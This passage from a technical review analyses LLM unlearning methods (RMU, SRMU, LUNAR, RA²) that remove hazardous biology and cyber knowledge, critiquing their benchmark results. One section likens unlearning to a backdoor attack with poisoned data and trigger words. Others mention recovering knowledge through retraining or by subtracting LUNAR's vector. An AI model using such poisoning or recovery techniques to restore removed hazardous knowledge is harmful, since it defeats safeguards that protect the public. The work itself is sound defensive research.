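Unlearning works at layer 7 in all three models but at layer 31 in none of them. Since the target is always five times as long as the original activation, length cannot explain the failure in the last layers. Between layers 7 and 31, the results are erratic. Unlearning in Yi-6B succeeds at layers 7 and 9 but barely lowers the biology score at layer 8, and in Mistral-7B, forgetting at layer 11 also lowers the MMLU score by more than 23 points. With only one score per layer, we can't tell how much of this variation comes from the random draw of u. A developer would still have to test several layers.

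Adaptive RMU doesn't remove the difficulty with related subjects either. When Dang and colleagues used it at layer 7 to make Zephyr-7B forget economics, law and physics, scores in those subjects fell to between 24% and 27%, but accuracy on the rest of MMLU also fell, from 58.9% to 39.4%. In another experiment, they replaced WikiText with the retain texts on general biology and computing. At layer 7, the biology score fell only from 63.7% to 62.6%. It came close to chance only at layers 6 and 10, where MMLU dropped to about 30%. A longer target may change hazardous activations more, but it doesn't make them easier to distinguish from benign ones.

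### Harmless questions that contain a hazardous word

Ordinary benchmarks can miss a drawback of this design because their harmless questions rarely contain hazardous vocabulary. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, by a team that overlaps with Dang and colleagues, tests this case. Following earlier work by Thaker and colleagues, the researchers took MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the forget set. In an anatomy question about a compressed facial nerve, it replaced a list of symptoms. The correct answer stays the same, so the change should make the question slightly easier. The original Zephyr-7B's accuracy did rise, from 58.4% to 59.8%.

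The unlearned models got worse. The last column gives the result after adding noise during training, which the next subsection explains.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU with the virus name | With the virus name, after training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7 | 43.3 | 56.6 |
| Random Steering Vector | 56.6 | 48.8 | 56.4 |

One irrelevant term lowered the RMU model's score by 9.5 points and the Adaptive RMU model's by 13.4. Scores fell much further in other models treated with RMU. Llama-3-8B dropped from 60.3% to 34.4% and Mistral-7B from 58.2% to 27.2%, barely above guessing. These two also scored only 34.7% and 25.0% on unaltered college biology questions. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B stayed within a point of the original on eight other benchmarks, including tests of common sense and reading, so a developer who relied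 on those would have seen no problem.

Methods that train the model's outputs did no better. The researchers tested six combinations based on preference optimization, which trains a model to make the forget text less likely or to prefer a refusal. With the virus name inserted, their scores ranged from 24.9% to 43.2%. Methods without random targets can therefore also be sensitive to forget words, and RMU is the less fragile choice on this test.

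The researchers compare unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which an attacker adds poisoned examples to the training data so that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears. In RMU, the forget texts correspond to the poisoned examples, their vocabulary to the trigger, and c·u to the behaviour it sets off. Training links certain words to a disruptive activation, and those words can turn up in innocent questions, although nobody intends an attack and the model gains no malicious skill. One such word is probably enough to affect the answer, because attention in the later layers can carry the disruption to the position where the model chooses its answer.

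This fits what Arditi and Chughtai saw, although the response is more gradual than a typical backdoor's. When they inserted two-word phrases from the forget set, phrases closer in meaning to their source document did more damage. Longer phrases also did more damage. The RMU model scored 52.7% with two-word phrases and 41.8% with sixteen-word phrases.

At layer 7, accuracy on the altered questions also fell as the target was made longer by raising c or β. The longer target that makes Adaptive RMU forget more thoroughly therefore also makes a stray word more harmful. The researchers recommend working in earlier layers, where a shorter target is enough.

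Sometimes no target length makes the model forget one set of articles while keeping the other. In a test on a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on BBC news, researchers measured how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones for articles to forget and articles to keep. The two scores were 64.1 and 55.8 at a length of c = 120, 43.2 and 36.3 at c = 140, and 13.7 and 18.0 at c = 150. The model lost both kinds of knowledge together, as one would expect when the two sets of articles are so alike.

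The target can affect benign text even without a trigger word. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang and colleagues replaced RMU's random vector with one that represents truthfulness. The unlearned Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B models then did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Those questions aren't about weapons or hacking, so the target must have some effect on answers to ordinary questions. This effect happens to help when the vector represents truthfulness, but there is no reason to expect a random vector to help.

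### How far added noise helps

The proposed repair, Random Noise Augmentation (RNA), aims to make the model less sensitive to the small disturbances that forget words cause. At each training step, RNA adds fresh, normally distributed noise to the frozen model's activation on the retain text. The retain loss then compares the activation of the model being trained with this noisy one.

On the questions with the virus name, noise recovered 5 of the 12.5 points (40%) that separated RMU from the original Zephyr-7B, and 81% of the gap for Adaptive RMU. It raised the RMU versions of Llama-3-8B from 34.4% to 47.3% and Mistral-7B from 27.2% to 42.2%, but both stayed well below their ordinary MMLU scores. Ordinary MMLU scores hardly changed. Forgetting became slightly weaker, as the average WMDP score rose by 1.6 points for RMU and 1.4 for Adaptive RMU on Zephyr-7B, and by 3.2 for RMU on Llama-3-8B.

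Noise may help RMU only with the virus name. With phrases of two, four, eight or sixteen words from the forget set, it made the RMU version of Zephyr-7B 0.4 to 1.8 points worse. Adaptive RMU still gained more than five points from noise with the two-word and four-word phrases. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of reducing overfitting, gave RMU about half the improvement that noise did on the virus-name test, but they made Adaptive RMU worse.

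The theory behind RNA is weaker than the best of these results. It estimates the probability that noise cancels the increase in loss caused by a forget word:

probability ≈ 1/2 − (1/π) · arctan( √(η/ν) / (1 + r) )

Here η is the variance of the disturbance from the forget word, ν is the variance of the added noise, and r compares how sensitive the loss is with and without the word. If η = ν and r = 1, the probability is 35%, and no amount of noise can raise it above 50%. The derivation assumes the finished model's activations are noisy, whereas RNA adds noise only to the training targets.

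In RMU, the noise has an average of zero and the retain loss is a squared distance, so the noise adds only a constant to the expected loss and leaves the average gradient unchanged. Any benefit must therefore come from the random variation in individual updates. This variation may simply weaken the unlearning, because the Adam optimizer makes less steady progress when gradients are noisy. The slightly higher WMDP scores would fit this explanation, as would the finding from the same experiments that models trained with noise relearned the hazardous material faster than those trained without it.

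## SRMU: using an importance map to choose which features to push

RMU and Adaptive RMU draw their target direction at random, without regard to which feature dimensions the hazardous text uses. Chen and colleagues think this is why both methods do poorly when forget and retain text are alike. In their view, hazardous and benign knowledge share some feature dimensions, and a method that disturbs every dimension damages both. Their method, SRMU (December 2025), scores each feature dimension by how active it is on forget text and on retain text. The score sets how far from zero the target lies in that dimension.

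### Three ways to score a feature

To build the importance map, the developer runs batches of forget text and retain text through the model and averages the activations at the target layer. This gives two averages for each feature, v_f on forget text and v_r on retain text. Chen and colleagues tried three formulas for combining them:

ratio score = log(1 + v_f / (v_r + ε))

difference score = max(0, v_f − λ·v_r)

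product score = v_f·v_r / (mean(v_f)·mean(v_r) + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and λ sets how much activity on retain text counts against a feature. The means in the product formula run over all features. The developer then divides every score by the largest, so the top feature scores 1. The denominator of the product formula is the same for every feature, so this division cancels it out.

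Suppose a layer has only four features, with the averages below. The last three columns give the normalized scores, with λ = 1.

| Feature | Forget average | Retain average | Ratio map | Difference map | Product map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.03 |

The ratio formula gives log(1 + 4) = 1.61 for the first feature, which is the largest value. It gives log(2) = 0.69 for the second, and dividing 0.69 by 1.61 gives 0.43.

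The ratio and difference maps both give the top score to feature 1, which is four times as active on forget text as on retain text. The product map gives the top score to feature 3, because it is highly active on both. Chen and colleagues describe the product map as a way to find shared features "that require cautious and controlled perturbation". But SRMU multiplies the target by the score, so with this map it pushes the shared features hardest, and it would have to invert the scores to push them cautiously.

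The ratio map is not very selective. A feature that is equally active on both texts still gets log(2) before normalization, and a feature scores zero only if its forget average is zero. Feature 3 is twice as active on retain text, yet it gets a quarter of the top score. The ratio also doesn't reflect how large the activations are. A feature with averages of 0.04 and 0.01 is almost inactive on both texts, but it would tie with feature 1. Of the three maps, only the difference map leaves many features out altogether.

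All three formulas work as described only if the averages are positive, but hidden activations can have either sign. With a forget average of −2 and a retain average of 1, the ratio formula takes the logarithm of −1, which is not a real number. With averages of −0.5 and 1, the score is negative, outside the 0-to-1 range Chen and colleagues give for the normalized map. The difference formula gives zero to a feature that averages −3 on forget text and 0 on retain text, even though it separates the two texts well.

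Taking absolute values would avoid these problems, and Chen and colleagues' code presumably does something similar, since it produced usable results. They released a replication package, but they give no rule for negative values in their paper. A feature that is 3 on half of the hazardous tokens and −3 on the other half has an average of zero, but its average absolute value is 3. Someone who rebuilt SRMU from the equations alone could therefore get a quite different map.

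### From the map to a target

The developer next picks +1 or −1 at random for each feature. These signs form a vector V, which Chen and colleagues call the Directional Misdirection Vector. With I for the normalized map and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, the target and the forget loss are:

target = c · V ⊙ I

forget loss = average over forget text of ‖h − target‖²

The retain loss and its weight α work as in RMU. The developer computes the map, then draws the signs in V and keeps them fixed. Training also follows RMU, except that the optimizer changes only the weights of the target layer.

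In SRMU's algorithm, the developer computes the importance map once, before training starts, so all hazardous texts share one target, as in RMU. However, Chen and colleagues call the map "dynamic" and write the target as if each hazardous text had its own map.

In the four-feature example, c = 10, the signs (+1, −1, −1, +1) and the ratio map give a target of (10, −4.3, −2.5, 4.3). The average forget activation, (4, 1, 2, 0.5), has to move by (6, −5.3, −4.5, 3.8) to reach it. Feature 3 has the lowest score but moves three quarters as far as feature 1. If its random sign had been +1, it would have moved by only 0.5. With such a short target, the signs affect the movement about as much as the scores do.

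A longer target makes the sizes of the movements more nearly proportional to the scores. With c = 100, the movements would be (96, −44, −27, 43). Real cases are probably closer to this example, because real activations are small compared with their targets. Dang and colleagues found that forget activations in the early layers of Zephyr-7B have lengths below 6.5, which is about 0.1 per feature when spread over the model's 4,096 dimensions. With c = 7.5, even a feature with a score of 0.1 would have a target of 0.75 or −0.75.

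A low score puts a feature's target near zero rather than near its original value. Under the difference map, feature 3 has a target of 0, so the loss pushes it from 2 to 0 on hazardous text, although a score of zero should mean that the method leaves it unchanged. Chen and colleagues call the target a displacement, which would be accurate if they added it to the original activation. The Random Steering Vector variant in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* does add a random direction to the original activation, and the entries of that direction can also be positive or negative.

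Multiplying the error in each feature by its score would also spare low-scoring features, since a feature with a score of zero would add nothing to the forget loss. Chen and colleagues list a mechanism that confines updates to high-importance regions as one of SRMU's three components, but the only such mechanism in their loss or algorithm is the target itself.

The optimizer may further weaken the link between a feature's score and how far it moves. AdamW, which Chen and colleagues used, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Weights that feed a feature with a distant target therefore don't, at first, move much faster than weights that feed a feature with a near one. At a learning rate of 0.00005, 150 steps change a weight by roughly 0.0075 if every step is in the same direction, so some high-scoring features may never get close to their targets. Measuring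 how far each feature moved in the trained model would test this, but Chen and colleagues report only benchmark scores.

### Results with WikiText as the retain set

Chen and colleagues tested SRMU only on Zephyr-7B. The table below gives the scores with WikiText as the retain set, which they call the low-entanglement setting. The last column averages the two WMDP scores.

| Method | MMLU | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP average |
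|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5 | 64.7 | 44.8 | 54.7 |
| RMU | 56.9 | 28.8 | 28.0 | 28.4 |
| Adaptive RMU | 55.0 | 25.3 | 26.7 | 26.0 |
| SRMU | 57.1 | 28.5 | 25.8 | 27.2 |

The SRMU paper also lists three older methods, LLMU, SCRUB and SSD, with scores taken from Dang and colleagues, who had taken them from Li and colleagues. None of the three brought the WMDP average below 41%, and all lowered MMLU more than RMU did.

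SRMU is ahead of RMU by 0.2 points on MMLU and 1.2 points on the WMDP average. Differences this small could easily be chance. WMDP has 1,273 biology questions and 1,987 cybersecurity questions, so each method's WMDP average has a standard error of about 0.8 points, compared with about 0.4 for MMLU. Almost all of SRMU's extra forgetting is in cybersecurity, since the two biology scores differ by only 0.3 points.

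Chen and colleagues write that SRMU defines the Pareto frontier here, the set of methods that no other method beats on both measures. By their own scores, Adaptive RMU is also on that frontier, because it forgets more than SRMU but keeps less general ability. A developer who cares most about forgetting might prefer Adaptive RMU.

The SRMU paper also doesn't make clear how it set the coefficient c. It says that RMU's coefficient is fixed at 7.5, following earlier work, although Li and colleagues and Dang and colleagues both used 6.5 for this model. The SRMU paper also reports choosing each method's coefficient by searching from 1 to 170 in steps of 10, which would skip 7.5.

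Using the same search for every method doesn't ensure comparable perturbation scales, although they argue that it does, because the same coefficient gives targets of very different lengths. RMU's random vector has length 1, so its target has length c. A vector of 4,096 entries, each +1 or −1, has length 64. If the scores in the map had a root mean square of 0.2 (an invented figure, since they don't report it), SRMU's target would be 12.8 times as long as RMU's at the same c.

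### Results with retain text on the same subject

The harder test uses the retain sets on general biology and computing that Li and colleagues collected but then replaced with WikiText. Chen and colleagues call this the high-entanglement setting, citing measurements of shared wording by Dang and colleagues.

Dang and colleagues sampled 1,000 documents from each set, calculated what share of the tokens in a retain document also occur in a forget document, and averaged the result over pairs of documents. The overlap was 20.8% for biology and 27.5% for cybersecurity. For pairs of adjacent tokens, it was 5.5% and 12.3%. Ordinary words such as "the" count towards these figures, and neither team gives the overlap with WikiText for comparison, so we can't tell how much more the sets have in common than any two collections of English text.

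Chen and colleagues claim in their abstract that SRMU remains effective "under 20-30% overlap". That range comes from these two token figures, one for each subject. Chen and colleagues did not vary the overlap to see where SRMU begins to fail.

The label "high entanglement" describes the texts better than the model. Both settings start from the same Zephyr-7B, so the overlap between its features for hazardous and general biology is initially the same. The settings differ only in the text that the retain loss protects. Wybitul and colleagues varied entanglement in the models themselves and found that more entanglement worsened the trade-off for three methods, including RMU.

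These are the results with retain text on the same subject:

| Method | MMLU | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5 | 64.7 | 44.8 | 54.7 |
| RMU | 51.9 | 48.5 | 41.1 | 44.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 51.2 | 49.3 | 37.7 | 43.5 |
| SRMU | 52.5 | 38.3 | 37.1 | 37.7 |

This is the best evidence for SRMU. SRMU removed 57% of the model's margin above chance, compared with 33% for RMU and 38% for Adaptive RMU, and its MMLU score was slightly higher than theirs. Its 7.1-point lead over RMU on the WMDP average is far too large to be explained by which questions the test happens to contain.

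Most of that lead comes from biology, where SRMU scored 10 to 11 points lower than the other two. In cybersecurity, it scored 4 points lower than RMU and only 0.6 lower than Adaptive RMU. The advantage was smaller in the subject with more shared wording, which is surprising for a method designed for entangled data. However, cybersecurity scores started closer to chance, so they had less room to fall.

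Dang and colleagues had already tried Adaptive RMU with the same retain sets and got quite different results. With the loss at layer 7, the cybersecurity score fell to 33.3% while MMLU stayed at 57.6%, both better than SRMU's scores, but biology hardly changed, at 62.6%. With the loss at layer 8, biology fell to 49.9% and cybersecurity to 33.9%, but MMLU dropped to 38.3%. They trained for 500 steps rather than 150, so these results are only roughly comparable with SRMU's. Still, moving the loss by one layer changed the biology score more than switching from RMU to SRMU did.

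Chen and colleagues conclude that the failure of the older methods is "structural rather than parametric", because extensive searches over settings did not remove it. But the search they describe covers only the coefficient. The weight on the retain loss, α, stayed at 1,200. A smaller α might let RMU forget more when the retain text resembles the forget text, but they don't report trying one, or trying a different layer.

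SRMU's longer targets may also have helped it, since a more distant target pulls harder against the retain loss, but length alone probably doesn't explain its lead. In the paper's search, RMU's target could be no longer than about 170, while SRMU's could have exceeded 2,000 under the assumption above. Adaptive RMU multiplies its coefficient by the length of the original activation, so the same search would have included targets of around 1,000, yet Adaptive RMU did little better than RMU.

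The main reason to use retain text on the same subject is to protect neighbouring knowledge, such as introductory virology and computer security, which RMU damages when the retain set is WikiText. Chen and colleagues report MMLU only as an average, so their results don't show whether SRMU protects these subjects. SRMU with same-subject text scores worse (52.5% on MMLU and 37.7% on WMDP) than ordinary RMU with WikiText (56.9% and 28.4%). A developer would have good reason to accept the worse scores only if SRMU preserved the neighbouring subjects much better.

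### What the ablations establish

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. Chen and colleagues ran theirs only with WikiText as the retain set.

| Version | MMLU | WMDP average |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.45 | 54.75 |
| RMU | 56.94 | 28.96 |
| Full SRMU | 57.10 | 27.17 |
| Target set to zero | 58.35 | 53.94 |
| No importance map | 51.65 | 25.03 |
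| All signs +1 | 28.76 | 24.30 |
| All signs −1 | 24.83 | 25.56 |
| Random direction with entries from 0 to 1 | 56.72 | 27.55 |

RMU's WMDP average is 29.0 here but 28.4 in the main comparison, and Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference. This 0.6-point gap is about half the lead they report for SRMU over RMU.

**Target set to zero.** In this version, the loss pushes every feature towards zero on hazardous text, as full SRMU does for features that score zero. The model scored close to the original on both tests, so the flaw in the target for low-scoring features seems to do little harm.

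Zeroing features can still do harm, since later layers would receive no information about the text if every activation leaving a layer were zero. Training probably hardly moved the activations. They are already short, so the forget loss starts small, while any drift on retain text is weighted by 1,200. Activations that differ from token to token are also hard to cancel. If the target applies only to the output of the MLP block, as the description of SRMU suggests, the skip connection carries much of the original activation past it. Low-scoring features probably stay near their original values in full SRMU for the same reasons.

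Without the importance map, every feature gets a score of 1. MMLU was 5.5 points lower than with full SRMU, and Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the map is necessary. But removing the map also lengthens the target. In the four-feature example, the ratio map has length 1.2 and a map of ones has length 2, so the target becomes 67% longer at the same c. In a real layer, where a few features may score far above the rest, the difference could be much larger.

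A longer target alone would produce the same pattern. When Dang and colleagues raised c in ordinary RMU, WMDP and MMLU scores both fell faster. The version without the map also unlearned more than full SRMU, averaging 25.0% on WMDP. Isolating the map's effect would require reducing c until the two targets were equally long, which Chen and colleagues don't report doing.

**Changes to the direction.** Chen and colleagues argue that V provides semantic control and a direction easier to interpret than RMU's. But V's signs are random, so they carry no information about what any feature represents. When they replaced V with random entries between 0 and 1, as in RMU, MMLU fell by 0.4 points and the WMDP average rose by 0.4. Both changes are within sampling error, so the results give no reason to prefer random signs to RMU's direction.

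That version is also the closest in the table to RMU with an importance map added. Its WMDP average is 1.4 points lower than RMU's and its MMLU score is 0.2 points lower, so any benefit from the map in this setting is small.

The two versions with identical signs lost nearly all general ability. Their WMDP scores are at chance because the models can no longer answer much of anything, so Chen and colleagues' term "strong forgetting" is too generous. The cause of the collapse is unclear. A vector of all +1s is exactly as long as V, so length can't explain the difference in results at the same c. A random vector with entries between 0 and 1 points within about 30 degrees of the all-ones vector, so direction alone is also an unlikely cause.

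Chen and colleagues also plotted MMLU against the drop in WMDP for the three maps. The ratio map did best, and the product map was competitive over part of the range. The difference map did worst, which they attribute to it leaving out too many features.

This order fits poorly with the theory behind SRMU. The product map beat the difference map, and the best map pushes nearly every feature to some extent. If the benefit came from sparing the features that benign text uses, the difference map should do well, because it is the only one that gives most of them a score of zero, and the product map should do worst, because it pushes shared features hardest. How broadly the target spreads over the features may matter more than which features score highest.

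A shuffled map would test this directly. The developer would compute the ratio map as usual, then assign its scores to features at random. The target would have the same length and mix of large and small entries, but no connection to the forget set. If SRMU worked as well with the shuffled map, its benefit would not come from selecting features. Chen and colleagues report no such control, and no ablations with same-subject retain text, the only setting in which SRMU has a clear lead.

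### Repeated runs and recovery

Chen and colleagues give no error bars for any SRMU score and mention no repeated runs with different random seeds. A new seed would change the signs in V and the order of the training text. They also report the best result from each search and mention no separate set of questions for choosing it, so the scores of all three methods are somewhat optimistic.

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, show how misleading single runs can be. They separate two sources of variation, the seed used to train the original model and the seed used to unlearn. If a researcher trains I models and unlearns each of them J times, the variance of the average score is:

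variance = (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J) / I

More unlearning runs reduce only the second term, the variance between runs. In Lanyon and colleagues' image-classification experiments, accuracy on the forgotten class after unlearning with UNSIR had a variance of about 39 between trained models and 23 between unlearning runs. Averaging ten unlearning runs on a single trained model would therefore reduce the variance only from 61 to 41. Across methods, the variance between trained models ranged from almost nothing to about 455 for a corrected version of SSD, so these figures can't be carried over to SRMU. Lanyon and colleagues found that the problem also extends to language models.

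Repeating the original training is practical when the model learns the unwanted facts in a short fine-tuning run. Lanyon and colleagues took about ten minutes to fine-tune a one-billion-parameter Llama model on made-up facts. Zephyr-7B learned its biology in pre-training, which takes far too much compute to repeat, so the nearest substitute is testing other models. Repeating the unlearning takes little compute, because each run is only 150 steps.

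Suppose that repeated runs of RMU and SRMU each varied with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of 2.8 points. SRMU's 1.2-point lead with WikiText would be less than half a standard deviation and could easily be chance, while its 7.1-point lead with same-subject text would be about two and a half standard deviations. The same-subject result is therefore more likely to hold up, but a few repeated runs would be much better evidence than this guess about the variation.

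Chen and colleagues also report no attempts to recover the knowledge using adversarial prompts, probes of the activations or further training. A model can score low right after unlearning and still retain the knowledge. In *RepSelect* (2026), several methods seemed to have removed a model's tendency to produce text on animal abuse, but one pass of retraining on such text almost fully restored it.

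## LUNAR and RA²: sending activations to a meaningful place

RMU's random vector and SRMU's random signs move hazardous activations to where later layers can make little use of them, and the model often answers with gibberish. A developer could instead move them toward activations that already produce sensible behaviour, as Li and colleagues first tried to do with CUT's novice-minus-expert vectors. Later work has tried targets that represent an admission of ignorance, the nearest harmless text, or concepts such as truthfulness or refusal.

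### LUNAR's unlearning vector

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection*, wanted a model to treat a forgotten fact like any other question it can't answer. Their method, LUNAR, starts from reference prompts that already make the model decline. These can be harmful requests, which a safety-trained model refuses, or questions about invented countries and laws, of which they wrote 200 with GPT-4. The developer averages the activations at one layer over each group of prompts and takes the difference:

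unlearning vector r = mean activation on reference prompts − mean activation on forget prompts

The target for forget text is the original activation plus r, and the target for retain text is the original activation. The loss is the average squared distance from these targets.

Suppose two forget prompts have activations (3, 1) and (1, 2), and the reference prompts average (0, 4). The forget mean is (2, 1.5), so r is (−2, 2.5), and adding r to each activation gives the targets (1, 3.5) and (−1, 4.5). The targets average (0, 4), like the reference prompts, but differ by the same amount as the original activations. Later layers can therefore distinguish the two prompts, which helps the model give a reply that fits each one. RMU's loss would give both prompts the same target.

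Researchers usually build steering vectors from opposites, such as harmful and harmless requests. LUNAR works with pairs that are not obvious opposites, such as questions about contract dates and requests for dangerous advice.

To choose the layer, Shen and colleagues compare the replies the model gives when its activations are redirected at each layer. They convert the replies into sentence embeddings, vectors that represent meaning, and pick the layer with the highest s₁ − s₂. The first term, s₁, is the similarity to a list of desired replies, such as an apology for not having the information, and s₂ is the similarity to replies that give the wrong reason. The second term matters when the reference prompts are harmful requests, because the model might otherwise call a question about a contract unethical.

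### Training a single matrix

LUNAR changes only the down-projection of one MLP block, which is the block's last weight matrix. No nonlinear function follows this matrix, so finding the new weights is a linear regression. If H holds the inputs to the matrix for all forget and retain tokens, and A holds the desired outputs, the solution is:

W = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ HᵀA

The small constant λ guarantees that the inverse exists. Inverting a large matrix takes a lot of computation, so in practice W is trained by gradient descent. As in any linear layer, the edit also affects retain inputs that resemble the forget inputs.

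Shen and colleagues estimate that LUNAR needs about a twentieth of the compute of older methods. In their example, training makes 20 passes over the data. The older methods run the whole model on every pass, while LUNAR runs it once, stores the inputs to the matrix and trains on those.

### What LUNAR's scores reward

The main tests use two sets of made-up facts, which the models first learned through fine-tuning. PISTOL contains contracts between invented companies, and TOFU contains facts about fictitious authors. Both test individual facts, whereas WMDP covers a field of hazardous knowledge.

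The deviation score combines forgetting and retention:

deviation = 100 × √(F² + (1 − R)²)

F and R measure the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on the forget set and the retain set, respectively. Zero is a perfect score. In the table below, DPO is a form of preference optimization that trains the model to prefer a refusal. Each cell gives the scores for Llama2-7B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2-7B.

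| Method | PISTOL | TOFU |
|---|---|---|
| LUNAR | 7.8 / 6.3 / 5.9 | 14.9 / 13.1 / 14.3 |
| DPO | 22.8 / 23.4 / 24.6 | 15.2 / 20.2 / 60.7 |
| Retraining without the facts | 34.1 / 26.1 / 33.0 | 31.7 / 32.5 / 36.1 |
| RMU | 58.6 / 38.3 / 60.4 | 64.8 / 62.1 / 69.1 |

LUNAR beats retraining by a wide margin on the deviation score, which is odd because a model that never saw the facts is the usual standard for successful unlearning. The retrained model probably guesses in the style of the dataset, and a guessed date or name sometimes overlaps with the right one, whereas LUNAR's admissions of ignorance rarely do. A model therefore scores better by declining to answer than by behaving like one that never learned the fact.

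LUNAR and RMU produce clearly different replies. When asked for a contract's effective date, the RMU model printed a number followed by repeated quotation marks and the word "name". A model treated with gradient ascent gave a wrong date. The LUNAR model replied that it could not determine the date and named both companies, much as the original model did before it learned the contracts. This reply is better for users than gibberish and safer than a confident wrong date.

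LUNAR also worked on general facts learned in pre-training. After unlearning, none of the five models tested gave answers that overlapped with the correct ones on the forget set, while overlap on the retain set ranged from 0.86 for Gemma-7B to nearly 1 for Qwen2.5-7B.

An attacker could try to undo the addition of a fixed vector r by subtracting it. If training had reached its targets exactly, this would restore the original activations. In the experiment, it recovered nothing in four of the five models and produced an overlap of 0.16 in Qwen2-7B. Shen and colleagues suggest that training stops short of the targets, and that recalling a specific fact requires a very precise activation. If so, the defence depends on imperfect training, and a model that fits the targets better could be easier to attack.

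### RA² and the nearest harmless text

LUNAR moves every forget token by the same vector, while *RA²* (Retain-Anchored Attraction; Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives each token its own destination, a small neighbourhood of activations from retain text. The method is meant to fix the weakness that makes RMU models fail on harmless questions containing a hazardous term. On Zephyr-7B, it works as follows.

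1. The developer runs WikiText through the model, collects activations at layer 7 and selects 5,000 of them as anchors. The selection repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from the anchors already chosen.
2. For each forget token, the program finds the three anchors that point in the most similar directions and gives the closest ones slightly more weight.
3. The forget loss pulls the token's activation towards those anchors.
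4. The retain loss penalizes any drift from the original model at layer 8, one layer higher, so that the layers above still receive familiar activations on retain text.
5. The optimizer updates the MLP down-projections in layers 5 to 8, while the anchors slowly follow new retain activations.

With h for the token's activation, rⱼ for an anchor and αⱼ for its weight, the loss is:

forget loss = average over forget tokens of Σ αⱼ · (1 − cos(h, rⱼ))

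total loss = 0.01 × forget loss + 260 × retain loss

Each αⱼ is proportional to exp(−d), where d is 1 minus the cosine. Anchors at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would get weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, so the destination is close to a plain average. The method for selecting anchors also matters little, since 5,000 of the 5,268 candidates are used. Choosing them at random instead changed the scores by at most 1.5 points.

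This loss doesn't reward distance from the original activation. Forgetting presumably happens because the pull towards Wikipedia text removes whatever made the hazardous token distinctive. The anchors have to be nearby, though. When Ling and colleagues replaced the three nearest anchors with a weighted average of all 5,000, the WMDP average rose from 29.4% to 47.1%. This is surprising, given that a single shared destination is enough for RMU. Perhaps most activations already point roughly towards the overall average, so the loss would change them little.

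Ling and colleagues also derive a bound on how far an activation can end up from the region that nearby retain activations occupy. If d is its distance from that region, δ the distance of its anchor destination from the region, and γ the fraction of the way it moves, then:

new d ≤ (1 − γ) · old d + γ · δ

If the old distance is 4, δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the new distance is at most 2.5. This bound applies to an activation that moves straight to its destination. Training moves activations only by changing shared weights, so applying the bound to training requires further assumptions about how those weights act.

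### Harmless questions in a hazardous setting

Ling and colleagues put ordinary MMLU questions in hazardous contexts in three ways. They repeated the virus-name test, placed a WMDP question before the MMLU question, or added the label "biosecurity risk" above it. The table gives averages over ten runs on Zephyr-7B. RMU-LAT is RMU combined with adversarial training on the activations.

| Model | WMDP average | MMLU | With virus name | After a WMDP question | With biosecurity label |
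|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.9 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| RMU | 27.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 | 50.2 |
| RMU-LAT | 29.7 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 | 42.3 |
| RA² | 29.5 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 56.7 |

When a WMDP question comes first, the RMU model scores close to chance, while the RA² model keeps about half of the original margin above chance. The 12.7-point gap between them is far larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 2.0 points for RMU and 0.6 for RA². The result for the biosecurity label is weaker evidence because it comes from single runs on what is probably a small test. The scores are all close to multiples of 1/64, which suggests only 64 questions and a sampling error of about six points.

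RA² also forgets slightly less than RMU, which could explain part of its lead. When Ling and colleagues raised the strength of the attraction by a third, the WMDP average fell to 28.1%, close to RMU's, and accuracy after a WMDP question dropped to 32.6%, only three points above RMU's. But a default-strength run in their ablations scored 28.3% and 43.0% on the same two measures, so RA²'s advantage at equal forgetting could be large or small.

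Adding noise to the training of a random-target method may help as much as RA² does on the virus-name test. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Adaptive RMU with noise scored about the same as RA² on a very similar version of the test. The RA² experiments don't include Adaptive RMU with noise, SRMU, or LUNAR. With the same model and retain text, SRMU scored slightly better than RA² on WMDP and MMLU, but Chen and colleagues did not test it on harmless questions in hazardous contexts.

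All three tests use general MMLU questions, so they don't establish whether RA² preserves introductory virology or computer security, where RMU does the most damage. The RA² model's replies can also be rough. Under a note about biosecurity, it correctly answered that red blood cells carry oxygen, but it garbled the words "contain" and "protein". The RMU model wrote about a group of people in 2019 instead.

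On Qwen3-8B, RA² lowered the WMDP average to 28.4%, compared with 30.8% for RMU. It also kept more of the original model's 72.9% MMLU score, at 66.6% compared with 57.3% for RMU. To get these results, Ling and colleagues had to change the weights on the two losses from 0.01 and 260 to 15 and 20, so a developer can't reuse settings from one model on another.

The comparison on MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting either the Harry Potter books or a set of BBC articles, is less clear. RA² reduced verbatim recall of the books from 99.8 to 12.9, while knowledge that the model should keep fell from 66.9 to 56.6. Retraining gives 14.2 and 69.1. Ling and colleagues report two different results for RMU, 17.7 and 53.2 in one table and 45.6 and 64.9 in another. RA² beats the first on both measures. Compared with the second, it reduces recall more but preserves less of the other knowledge. On the news articles,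 RMU barely reduced verbatim recall (from 58.4 to 52.6 at best), while RA² reduced it to 31.6 and lost about six points of the knowledge that should be kept. Neither method improved the benchmark's privacy score much.

### Random and meaningful directions compared

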